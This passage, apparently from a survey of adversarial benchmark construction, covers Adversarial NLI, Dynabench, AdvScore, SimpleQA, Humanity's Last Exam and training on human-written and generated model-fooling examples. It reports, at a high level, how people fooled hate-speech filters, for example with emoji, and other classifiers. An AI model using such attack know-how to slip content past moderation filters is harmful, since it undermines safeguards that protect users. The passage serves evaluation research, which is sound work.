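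Even among those seven groups, a model may judge the same sentence differently depending on which group it names. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) swaps the group named in 421 HateCheck sentences and compares the labels and explanations from four recent language models. It concludes that the models do not measure hate consistently across groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) audits five commercial services and finds that they missed some hate and blocked some harmless text.

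A high score on HateCheck is also weaker evidence now than it was in 2020, because models may have trained on the public test. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck and the Learning from the Worst data, but could rule out earlier exposure to those datasets only for Flan-T5. Nobody appears to have published results for the 2025 or 2026 moderation services on the emoji test, so it is unclear whether they share the weakness it tests for.

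The older models' results are the best reason not to treat a good HateCheck score as proof that a filter can withstand attack. The fourth model attacked in Learning from the Worst scored 95%, yet 27.7% of the fourth round's entries fooled it. The model that Kirk and colleagues started with scored 96%, but writers using emoji fooled it more than 60% of the time in their first week. OpenAI's model, which scored 99%, may have similar weaknesses, and finding them would take another round of people trying to fool it.

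## Using the examples as a test set

A filter can pass a fixed test such as HateCheck and still fail against determined writers. Researchers can collect the examples that fooled a filter into a new test and run it on any model without paying writers again. But a model's score on that test depends on which model the writers were trying to fool as well as on how good the tested model is.

### The opponent that scored zero

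Nie and colleagues built the test sets of Adversarial NLI entirely from verified model errors. The BERT model that writers tried to fool in the first round therefore scored 0% on that round's test. It got 91.3% of the ordinary SNLI test right, and its label matched the writer's on 70.3% of the examples written to fool it in the first round, but the test excluded those matches. The 0% score therefore doesn't indicate how often the model errs in use or whether it is better than another model.

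The scores of other models also depend on the opponent. The table gives the percentage of examples that each model got right. "Ordinary data" means SNLI and MNLI, and "all data" adds FEVER and the training examples from Adversarial NLI. XLNet never served as an opponent.

| Model | Round 1 (against BERT) | Round 2 (against RoBERTa) | Round 3 (against RoBERTa) | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
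| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 | 90.8 |
| BERT, all data | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 | 91.8 | 89.6 |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 | 91.0 |

Trained on the same ordinary data, RoBERTa beats BERT on both ordinary tests and on the round written against BERT. It loses to BERT on the two rounds written against RoBERTa, and the 6.7-point gap in the third round is too large to be chance. Trained on all the data, RoBERTa beats XLNet on the first round and loses to it on the next two. Those gaps are small and the rounds differ in other ways, but the ranking of the two models depends on which round is used as the test.

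Nie and colleagues also reserved some writers, whose examples appeared only in the test sets. On those examples, the three models trained on all the data scored 3 to 5 points lower than on the test as a whole. The two models trained on ordinary data scored about the same on both, so the reserved writers' examples were probably no harder. Part of the other models' gain from Adversarial NLI therefore probably came from familiarity with particular writers.

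### When being different pays

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object that tests of this kind reward a model for differing from the opponent, even if it is no better. A new model can do well by making fewer errors than the opponent or just by making different ones, since the test leaves out the examples that would expose those different errors.

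Suppose people write 1,000 valid examples, and model A, the opponent, gets 200 of them wrong. Those 200 become the test.

| Model | Errors in all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the opponent | 200 | 200 | 80% | 0% |
| B, as good as A | 200 | 120 | 80% | 40% |
| C, worse than A | 300 | 60 | 70% | 70% |
| D, a repaired copy of A | 150 | 150 | 85% | 25% |

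Model C is the worst of the four but ranks first, because its 240 errors on examples that A got right don't lower its score. Model D is the best, since it corrects 50 of A's mistakes and adds none, but it ranks third. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a team could exploit this by training a model on text that the opponent never saw, so that the two models' mistakes overlap less.

Their second objection is that selecting for failure can remove whole skills from the test. If the model people are trying to beat is already good at a skill the task requires, few examples of that skill will get in. In Beat the AI, for instance, only 8% of the questions written against BiDAF had a plainly stated answer, compared with 57% in SQuAD. A later model could become much worse at finding such answers and still score almost as well on the BiDAF set.

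Bowman and Dahl consider the ordinary tests of the time too easy and too carelessly labelled. They want tests that cover the full range of a task, have reliable labels, don't reward social bias, and are large enough to detect real differences. The last requirement is the best argument for difficult examples. By their account, a few thousand examples are enough to distinguish 80% accuracy from 81%, but distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. When good models answer nearly every question correctly, most of the examples don't help to tell them apart. Bowman and Dahl would make tests harder through better design and more careful labelling, because they think selecting examples that one model gets wrong is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test.

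### Rankings under eighteen opponents

Having people write a new test against each of many opponents would be very expensive. Phang and colleagues used automated filtering instead, which let them repeat the selection with each of 18 models as the opponent. Their program trained many simple classifiers on the opponent's internal representation of each example. It removed the examples that most of these classifiers got right, then repeated the process on the rest. The researchers then ran all 18 models on the remaining examples.

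Filtering with stronger opponents made the tests harder but also changed how the models ranked. On the two NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, strong opponents badly scrambled the ranking. On two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the exact order changed with the opponent.

Some of this is noise. After the researchers filtered MNLI with the strongest opponents, all eighteen models scored between 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. A score of 40% on 1,000 examples has a margin of error of about 3 points, so many neighbours could swap places with a new sample.

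When Phang and colleagues tested a model on examples filtered with the same base model, it nearly always ranked several places lower than it did on the full dataset. The few exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. Noise doesn't explain this pattern, because random shuffling would have moved some mid-ranked models up, and none rose.

There is less evidence from tests that people wrote. Phang and colleagues trained their models only on ordinary data, then tested them on Adversarial NLI and the questions from Beat the AI. Both sets were harder than ordinary tests for all the models, and stronger models still tended to do better. But RoBERTa scored well below chance on the two rounds of Adversarial NLI written against it. Most other models scored at chance on those rounds, and only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a newer model, scored clearly above chance. Only two of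 the models had served as opponents, so the researchers don't draw a firm conclusion. They recommend testing a wide range of models and never using the opponent's own score to show how hard a test is.

### The case for fresh rounds

Kiela and colleagues expected objections like these when they presented Dynabench. To avoid fitting a test too closely to one model, they propose collecting examples against several, as they did in the fourth NLI round. They also propose scoring every model on all past rounds and on any good fixed test, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight, in case writers concentrate on one weakness and later models lose abilities that earlier ones had. They compare the changing test to the annual machine-translation contests, where nobody expects scores from 2016 to be comparable with those from 2014.

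They concede that no choice of opponents can account for models that don't exist yet. They hope that a varied group of good models will fail in roughly the places where future models also struggle, but admit this isn't guaranteed. They also thought the problem was not yet serious, because results on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically between models. That is true of the models trained on all the data, which are within five points of one another on the second and third rounds, but rankings often depend on differences of a few points.

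Using several opponents would reduce model C's advantage in the invented case if C, or a model like it, were among them, because the test would then include C's own errors. New rounds help in a similar way, since writers have a reason to test an old skill again when a new opponent has lost it. Neither remedy brings back examples that test the skills all the opponents share. Only examples collected without regard to any model's failures can do that. Kiela and colleagues agree that the ideal is to use both kinds, adversarial examples to measure worst-case performance and the others to measure average performance.

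### AdvScore: hard for models, answerable by people

A flawed question can stump both models and people. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, therefore compare models' answers with people's. Their measure, AdvScore, is high when skilled people can answer a question and skilled models can't.

It uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a person or model answers correctly is

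*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*γ*(*β* − *θ*)))

where *β* is the test-taker's skill, *θ* is the question's difficulty, and *γ* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with skill. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. If skill makes no difference to who gets a question right, *γ* is close to zero. An ambiguous question such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", which could mean the American state or the country, may behave like this, even if its success rate is the same as that of a hard but fair question.

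After fitting the model to everyone's answers, Sung and colleagues calculate three quantities for each question:

- The margin, *μ*, is the probability that a skilled person answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means the average of those who score above the mean for their own group.
- The disagreement, *δ*, is the average spread in that probability among the most skilled people.
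- The discriminability, *κ*, is 1 − e^(−*I*), where *I* is the total information that the question gives about skill.

The last of these is simpler than it looks. The information at a given skill is *γ*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is *γ* times the slope of the probability curve. The curve rises from 0 to 1, so the total is *γ* and *κ* is 1 − e^(−*γ*). The score is then

AdvScore = *μ* / (1 + *δ*) × (1 + *κ*)

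Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1, skilled people have a skill of 1, and skilled models have a skill of 0. People then have a 62% chance of answering correctly and models 38%, so the margin is 0.24. With *κ* at 0.63 and a disagreement of 0.05, the score is 0.38. A negative score means the question is easier for models than for people.

Sung and colleagues scored four datasets using answers from people and from models released up to 2024. A dataset's score is the average over its questions.

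| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | Disagreement | Discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| Quizbowl questions from Trick Me If You Can | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Fool Me Twice | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

(The paper's text gives 0.13 as the margin for the Quizbowl questions, but 0.09 is the figure that fits the formula.)

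Bamboogle consists of general-knowledge questions that require combining two facts. For AdvQA, the researchers' own dataset, trivia writers composed 399 questions in spring 2023 with an interface that showed them the answers of several small models. Editors and players then cut the set to 182. When the researchers added models year by year, the Quizbowl questions had the highest score in 2020, but that score then fell sharply. The scores for Fool Me Twice and Bamboogle have been below zero since 2022. AdvQA's score declined least.

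The comparison between datasets is less reliable than the trend over time, because different people answered each set. A team of trivia players is a stronger human baseline than a group of crowd workers. Crowd workers answered Bamboogle, and one of them replied "No idea" to "Who directed the highest grossing film?", while GPT-4 correctly named James Cameron. Trivia teams would probably have raised Bamboogle's score. AdvQA also benefited because the researchers dropped questions that players complained about during the contest.

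Sung and colleagues include the disagreement term to penalise ambiguous questions, but it doesn't quite do that. If a question is so ambiguous that skill doesn't matter, the formula gives every expert a 50% chance, so the spread is zero and there is no penalty. The penalty is largest for questions that separate one expert from another, and those questions may be clear. In the table, the two datasets with the highest discriminability also have the most disagreement. An ambiguous question still gets a score near zero because its margin is near zero, and in practice the penalty changes these scores by a tenth at most.

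Someone with a small budget could apply the main idea without the full procedure by having a few dozen people of known background answer a sample of the test, then looking closely at any question that the best of them get wrong.

### The fooling rate as a score

A fooling rate is fairer to the model being attacked than a test built from its errors, because the rate also counts the failed attempts. Bowman and Dahl criticize adversarially selected tests, but they think occasional contests could be useful if they compared how hard it is to find valid examples that fool each of several systems. An ordinary test would still measure progress between contests.

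Such a contest needs the same controls as a comparison between an old opponent and its retrained version: random assignment, and matching passages, pay, number of tries and checks. Writers also shouldn't know which model they face. Both models should give the same kind of feedback, because a writer who sees a model's confidence scores can work towards a mistake more easily than one who sees only its answer. If one model replies much more slowly, writers may give up on it sooner. The fooling rate should count only verified errors, since a model that handles ambiguous examples differently could otherwise win or lose because of the writers' mistakes.

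An organiser of these contests needs about 3,200 attempts against each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between fooling rates of 10% and 8%, and more if a few writers produce most of the attempts. Kiela and colleagues estimate that collecting and checking an Adversarial NLI example costs about $1.00, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. At $1.00 an attempt, comparing two models would cost about $6,400, and adding a third would mean hiring writers again. A fixed test set can be reused on any number of models with no further collection cost.

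### SimpleQA and a weak filter

Some widely used tests of chat models were also collected adversarially, although their makers don't always use the term. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Paid trainers wrote each question, looked at answers from four OpenAI models, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4.

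This rule is much weaker than Adversarial NLI's. If each of four models has an independent 50% chance of answering correctly, a question passes 15 times in 16, compared with once in 16 if all four had to fail. The difference is smaller in practice because real models tend to make the same mistakes, but the weaker rule explains why models from the opponents' own family did not score near zero. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, got 38.2% right.

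Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models to check whether the questions were hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, which suggests that the questions were hard for Claude models too. It declined to answer 35% of the questions, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, but was right on 44.5% of those it attempted, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

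A second trainer answered every question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues dropped any question on which the two answers disagreed. They then had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the remaining questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers wrong. Fifteen were actually right, and 13 were the trainer's mistakes. The other 28 revealed problems with the questions, such as reputable websites giving different dates, so the researchers estimate that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

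In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) report further problems (wrong labels, repetitive questions and an uneven spread of topics) and offer a cleaned set of 1,000 questions. They work at Google, whose Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on the cleaned set, 55.6 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5. The best score in Wei and colleagues' results was 44.8, by OpenAI's o1-preview. Both scores combine the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly, but the questions differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress.

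### Humanity's Last Exam and a strong filter

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), question writers had to beat several of the best models of the day at once. The exam has 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 experts, on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. One question, on Biblical Hebrew, asks for all the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms.

Before submitting a question, the writer tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more versions of o1 if the question had no image. Every model had to fail if the question called for an exact answer, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed, a fooling rate of about 19%. This rate counts apparent errors and requires nearly all the models to fail on the same question.

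The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, a total of $500,000. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. The organisers awarded the prizes based on their judgement of quality, so writers had a reason to do more than just beat the models.

The table shows the scores from early 2025. "Calibration error" measures how far a model's stated confidence was from its actual accuracy.

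| Model | Used to screen questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% | 80% |

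The screening models scored above zero because a chat model can answer the same question differently each time. Phan and colleagues kept the questions that a model got right on the second run, and warn that small changes near zero are not good evidence of progress. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone could earn up to 4.8% on average. Four of the eight models scored below 4.8%.

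The half-point gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 can't be used to rank them. Writers had discarded questions because o1 could answer them, but had not done the same for DeepSeek-R1, and the two models took slightly different tests. Models that were not used in the screening also did badly, which is better evidence that the test is hard in general.

Phan and colleagues take the calibration errors as a sign that the models fail to recognise when a question is beyond them. Selecting questions that models got wrong could produce much the same result. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence and gets 800 right. If a test keeps only the 200 it got wrong, the model will be 80% confident on that test and get every question wrong. Models not used in the screening had similar calibration errors, but they probably share many mistakes with those that were. A better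 test of overconfidence would use questions chosen without regard to whether models answer them correctly.

### Wrong answers in a hard exam

Under the mislabelling formula, a test that keeps only the questions strong models get wrong should end up with a larger share of wrong answer keys, since a correct model appears to fail when the key is wrong. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields read the submissions to Humanity's Last Exam in two rounds, but they did not have to verify a solution if this would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid people to report errors, hired students to work through a sample of questions, and removed questions that a model could answer easily with a web search.

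Phan and colleagues then estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers. The estimate comes from an audit of 200 questions, so it has a margin of error of about 5 points. Question writers could reply to their critics during the audit. After outside critics raised doubts about biology, chemistry and health, the organisers had several experts review a sample of questions from those subjects and found 18% disagreement. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%. They argue for the lower figure because a single reviewer can miss an obscure paper that settles the answer. But some questions draw on the writer's own unpublished experiments, which a reviewer may be unable to check.

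If all the disputed answers are wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 85%. When the exam came out, the share of disputed answers was larger than the score of any model in the table. *HLE-Verified* (2026), an outside revision, sorts the exam's defects into faulty questions, faulty answers and faulty worked solutions. Some questions leave out a condition needed to solve them, and some answers give only part of what the question asks for. A faulty worked solution does not affect scores if the final answer is right.

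Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They keep a private set of questions to detect models that have trained on the public ones, and have announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will update with corrections and new questions. They think a high score would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but would not by itself mean that a model could do research independently.

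### What to report with a score

Anyone who publishes a score on such a test should supply enough detail for readers to see how the selection affected it.

- Name the opponent or opponents, with versions, settings and training data. Leave them, and models built on the same base, out of any ranking.
- State the acceptance rule: how many models had to fail, how many tries the writers had, and who or what judged the answers. Give the number of examples that people attempted, submitted and lost to checking.
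- Give a human score from people who neither wrote nor checked the examples, and describe their expertise. Mention whether they could look things up. SimpleQA's third trainer, who matched 94.4% of the answers, used websites, so that figure is no target for a model that answers from memory.
- Collect an ordinary test set from the same kind of material, with the same instructions and checks but no opponent, and print the two scores side by side. If a new model gains on the adversarial set and loses on the ordinary one, it may only have exchanged the opponent's mistakes for its own.

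## Training on the examples

Most examples that people write to fool a model end up in training sets. Adversarial NLI has 162,865 training examples and 3,200 test examples, and its training set includes examples that failed to fool the model, which the test set excludes. Someone paying for such a collection will want to know whether a model learns more from it than from the same number of ordinary examples.

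### The equal-size comparison

Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa models in pairs, using the same amount of data for both models in each pair. For one of the two, Adversarial NLI's training set replaced some of the SNLI and MNLI examples. The table gives the percentage of development examples that each model got right.

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
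| A sample of ordinary data, plus 163,000 more ordinary examples | 45.1 | 26.1 | 27.1 | 92.5 | 89.8 |
| The same sample, plus 163,000 adversarial examples | 72.6 | 42.9 | 42.0 | 92.3 | 90.3 |
| All 943,000 ordinary examples | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| 780,000 ordinary and 163,000 adversarial examples | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

In the first pair, the swap raised first-round accuracy from 45.1% to 72.6% and changed the two ordinary scores by at most half a point. In the second pair, adversarial examples made up 17% of the data, and the result was similar. Using all the ordinary data instead of a smaller set added only 2.9 points in the first round.

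Adversarial examples can therefore replace some ordinary ones with little or no loss in performance, and they prepare a model well for more examples of the same kind. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having people try to beat a model, because SNLI's passages are short image captions and Adversarial NLI's are paragraphs. A model might have gained as much from statements people wrote about those paragraphs with no model to beat.

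It is also unclear what the models learned. Nie and colleagues trained and tested another RoBERTa on the statements without the passages. It got 46.3% of the second-round test right and 42.8% of the third. With the passages, RoBERTa got 48.9% and 44.4%, so the passages added only about two points. A statement-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored no better than guessing on these rounds, so the useful patterns must have come from the newer data. Much of the improvement in the later rounds could come from familiarity with how people phrase each kind of statement.

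Nie and colleagues think these tests are simply very hard. They point out that a RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI scored 86.3% on MNLI, where no statement-only model scored above 62%. That is good evidence that the model learned inference from the data. But leaving out ordinary data lowered its scores. RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 90.8% on MNLI. The drop was larger on SNLI, from 92.6% to 83.5%.

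### Random assignment to an opponent

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, isolated the effect of the model in the loop by assigning workers to groups at random. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and a third wrote questions without a model. The three groups, 741 people in all, wrote questions about the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and the two adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question the model got wrong. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

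The researchers then built training sets of equal size. If two of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two in a set of successful attacks. They put two of the same five, chosen at random, in a set of attempted attacks, and two of the third group's questions about that passage in an ordinary set. Each set had about 11,300 training questions. The researchers built three more sets in the same way from the questions written against ELECTRA.

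The table shows how RoBERTa, which had not been an opponent, performed after training on the BERT sets. The scores are averages of the published F1 figures. "Hard" covers the three question sets from Beat the AI, and "outside" covers the 12 MRQA datasets. The "original" questions are the 23,100 that Kaushik and colleagues used to train the opponents.

| RoBERTa's training questions | Hard | Outside |
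|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| Successful attacks | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Attempted attacks | 46.2 | 55.6 |
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 57.5 |
| Original and successful attacks | 50.0 | 55.8 |
| Original and attempted attacks | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| Original and ordinary | 42.2 | 61.4 |

RoBERTa scored 9.4 points higher on the hard tests after training on attempted attacks than after training on ordinary questions, but averaged 1.9 points lower on the 12 outside datasets. One of those datasets, DROP, was itself collected adversarially, which makes the attempted attacks look better on average. RoBERTa scored 51.2 on DROP after training on attempted attacks and 38.9 after training on ordinary questions. Without DROP, ordinary questions lead by 3.2 points. Adding the original questions to the training data narrowed the gap but did not close it. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead, ordinary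 questions gave significantly better results on nine of the 12 outside datasets.

Training on successful attacks gave the worst results on the outside tests. Adding them to the original questions lowered RoBERTa's score on those tests from 59.1 to 55.8. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does.

Nie and colleagues had found the opposite. With equal amounts of each, verified errors were much better training data than unverified examples, and by the later rounds models trained on the unverified examples did no better than guessing. But the development sets consisted entirely of verified errors, so only the verified training data matched the test data. Kaushik and colleagues saw a smaller effect of the same kind. RoBERTa scored 71.2 on held-out successful attacks after training on other successful attacks, and 69.8 after training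 on attempted ones.

Wrong labels may explain some of the harm from training on successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues had validators check only about 20% of the questions, and dropped all the work of anyone whose checked questions were wrong at least 20% of the time. Most of the "successful" set therefore consists of apparent model errors that validators did not check. Wrong labels are likely to be concentrated in this set, because a wrong label can make a correct model answer look like an error. A model trained on a fully checked set might have done better.

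The writers' choice of questions probably mattered too. Each BERT development set has 1,130 questions, and the number beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the set of attempted attacks and 50 in the set of successful ones. Questions beginning with "who" declined in the same order. The opposing model was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers asked fewer of them. A model trained on the attacks therefore gets less practice with such questions, which the outside tests may include.

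In the study of assistants described earlier, by contrast, adversarial collection was 6.8 points ahead on MRQA after only 2,000 questions in each arm. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that the advantage is greater when data are scarce, because adversarial questions are more varied. Fewer than 2% of their questions fooled the opponent, compared with about 27% of those Kaushik and colleagues collected against BERT, judging by the sizes of their sets. Three validators also checked every question in the assistants study. It was in effect testing attempted attacks with reliable labels, which ought to help, though it isn't obvious that this alone could turn a small loss into a seven-point lead.

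### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round was too few to show what adversarial data can do. In their twenty-round study, described earlier, one group wrote examples against no model, one against a static model and one against a dynamic model. For each round, they trained RoBERTa on everything a group had written up to that point. They then tested it on examples that they and other specialists had written without a model.

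Training on ordinary data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but that accuracy then levelled off. By the twentieth round, the model trained on the dynamic group's data scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on the static group's data scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. People scored 93.2%. The dynamic group had the fewest examples left after checking, so the amount of data does not explain its higher score.

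The dynamic group's statements averaged 12.1 words, compared with 10.1 for the ordinary group, and used somewhat more varied vocabulary. They were also harder to label without the passage. A classifier given only the statements labeled 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary group's. The dynamic group's sentences grew more complex from round to round, while the other two groups' did not.

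This result settles one disagreement by showing that adversarial data can improve a model even on a test that nobody wrote to fool a model. It also shows that, for these passages, retraining the opponent yields better training data than keeping it fixed. However, the specialists drew loosely on the types of inference found in Adversarial NLI, so their test may contain more of the difficulties that adversarial writers favour than a random set of statements would.

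Wallace and colleagues don't settle the disagreement about outside tests. They tried their final models on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shared words to decide that one sentence follows from another, and on a part of MNLI drawn from other kinds of text. All three models did about as well as the model they had started from. Ordinary data didn't help either, so ten passages were probably too few to teach a model anything general.

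The number of retraining rounds alone also can't explain why Kaushik and colleagues got a different result. The static group wrote against a model that was never retrained, yet its data also overtook the ordinary data. A bigger difference is how thoroughly each study covered its passages. Wallace and colleagues collected about 700 examples per passage, while Kaushik and colleagues had about three in each BERT set. Writers who avoid what the model does well may still cover most of a passage when they produce 700 examples, but they leave gaps when they produce only three.

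An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, so a fair comparison on equal budgets would match ten dynamic rounds with twenty ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still prefer the dynamic data, because the ordinary group's later examples added so little. But someone who can afford only the equivalent of the first few rounds would do better with ordinary collection.

The choice of model mattered almost as much as the choice of data. Switching from RoBERTa to ALBERT, a newer model, and keeping the ordinary data raised the score by about 4 points, compared with 5.5 for keeping RoBERTa and switching to dynamic data. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained on the ordinary data, 84.6% with the static group's data and 85.8% with the dynamic group's. It made 16% fewer errors with dynamic data than with ordinary data, a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's 26%.

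### Why progress can stall

The limit on repeated retraining that Shirali and colleagues proved comes from new models making errors on examples collected in earlier rounds. If builders could always train a model that made no errors on the data they had, each new model would be right on every case that had fooled an earlier one, so no case could fool two models. A majority vote of three models would then always be right, because at most one of them could be wrong on any case.

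By the same reasoning, if no two models share an error, at most twenty can have error rates above 5%, because twenty non-overlapping sets of errors, each covering 5% of the cases, would cover all of them.

In practice, builders must accept some error rate, ε, on their training data, so their models can repeat old mistakes. This is why the earlier guarantee for a vote of three models was an error on the order of ε² instead of zero.

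The guarantee covers the vote of all the models, but many teams would release only the latest one. It also assumes that the original data resemble the cases that matter. If they don't, the error limit gains a second term, ε multiplied by a measure of how different the two are. If ε is 1% and the difference is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first term is about 0.01% and the second about 0.5%, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from the poor starting sample. Collecting a better ordinary sample may then be more useful than another round of attacks.

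Shirali and colleagues also describe a nested design that does better in theory. The builders run three rounds and treat the vote of the resulting models as a single model. Writers find the errors of that vote, and the builders add them to the data and run three more rounds. After three such cycles, a vote of the three votes has an error on the order of ε³. This takes nine rounds of writing. One more level of nesting would take 27, which is more than the researchers knew of in any real study.

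In the simulations, runs that did well early settled at a lower error than the others, which did not catch up even after more rounds. If real collections behave the same way, an organiser whose models have stopped improving should change part of the design before paying for another round.

### Generating questions from human examples

Because human-written examples are expensive, researchers have trained models to generate more. For *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), Bartolo and colleagues trained a question generator on the 30,000 training questions from Beat the AI and 10,000 from SQuAD. One model picked likely answers in a passage, and the generator wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then answered each question. The researchers kept the intended answer if at least five models gave it. Otherwise, they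 used an answer that at least two models gave, or discarded the question if no two agreed.

When RoBERTa was trained only on generated questions, filtering them and correcting their answers raised its F1 score on the Beat the AI questions written against it from 32.4 to 45.9. Training on the human-written questions gave 54.2, so the generated ones were a poor replacement, though still useful as a supplement. The researchers therefore trained RoBERTa on 314,811 generated questions first and then on the human-written ones.

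They then had new writers try to fool the trained models. Each writer was randomly assigned one of four models, without being told which, and could write at most 50 questions. An expert checked every apparent error. Each fooling rate reported below is the average of the individual writers' rates, so that a few prolific writers could not dominate it.

| RoBERTa's training questions | F1 on questions written against RoBERTa | Fooling rate (verified errors) |
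|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and Beat the AI | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| Those, plus 314,811 generated questions | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| Those, plus 1.5 million more generated questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The generated questions halved the fooling rate while adding only 4.9 points to the test score. Bartolo and colleagues suggest that fixed adversarial tests may understate gains against live writers. Such tests can also overstate them. In the first two rows, adding the Beat the AI questions doubled the test score, but new writers still fooled the model almost as often. The last two rows have nearly the same test score but noticeably different fooling rates. Measuring whether a model has become harder for people to fool therefore requires having people attack it again.

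More generated data was not always better. With the first batch, RoBERTa improved on most of the MRQA datasets. Adding 1.5 million questions about other Wikipedia passages raised its score on one of these datasets, SearchQA, to 34.3, but on another, TriviaQA, it scored 65.5. The model trained only on human questions scored 25.5 on SearchQA and 70.8 on TriviaQA.

### Imitating human attacks

In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) asked whether imitations of one round of attacks could protect a model against later rounds. They trained a generator on Adversarial NLI's first round in two ways. In direct imitation, the generator received a passage and a label and wrote a statement to match. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steered the generator, word by word, toward text that fit the label. This method often recombined phrases from real attacks.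 For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with one about the Crystal Mountain resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

For comparison, the researchers used TextFooler, a program that replaces the most informative words in a text with similar ones. They also judged for themselves whether the labels were right for 100 examples generated by each method.

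| BERT's training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Generated examples with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 | |
| Plus TextFooler's changes | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 | 51% |
| Plus direct imitations | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 | 39% |
| Plus guided imitations | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 78% |

Both kinds of imitation raised accuracy on later rounds by 7 to 11 points. Nie and colleagues' results are a useful comparison, because they had trained BERT on the same starting data and got almost identical scores (44.2%, 32.6% and 29.3% on the three rounds). When they added 45,000 real examples from the second round, BERT scored 45.2% on that round and 33.4% on the third. Training on guided imitations of the first round gave a score close to theirs on the second round and a higher one on the third, without people writing any more examples.

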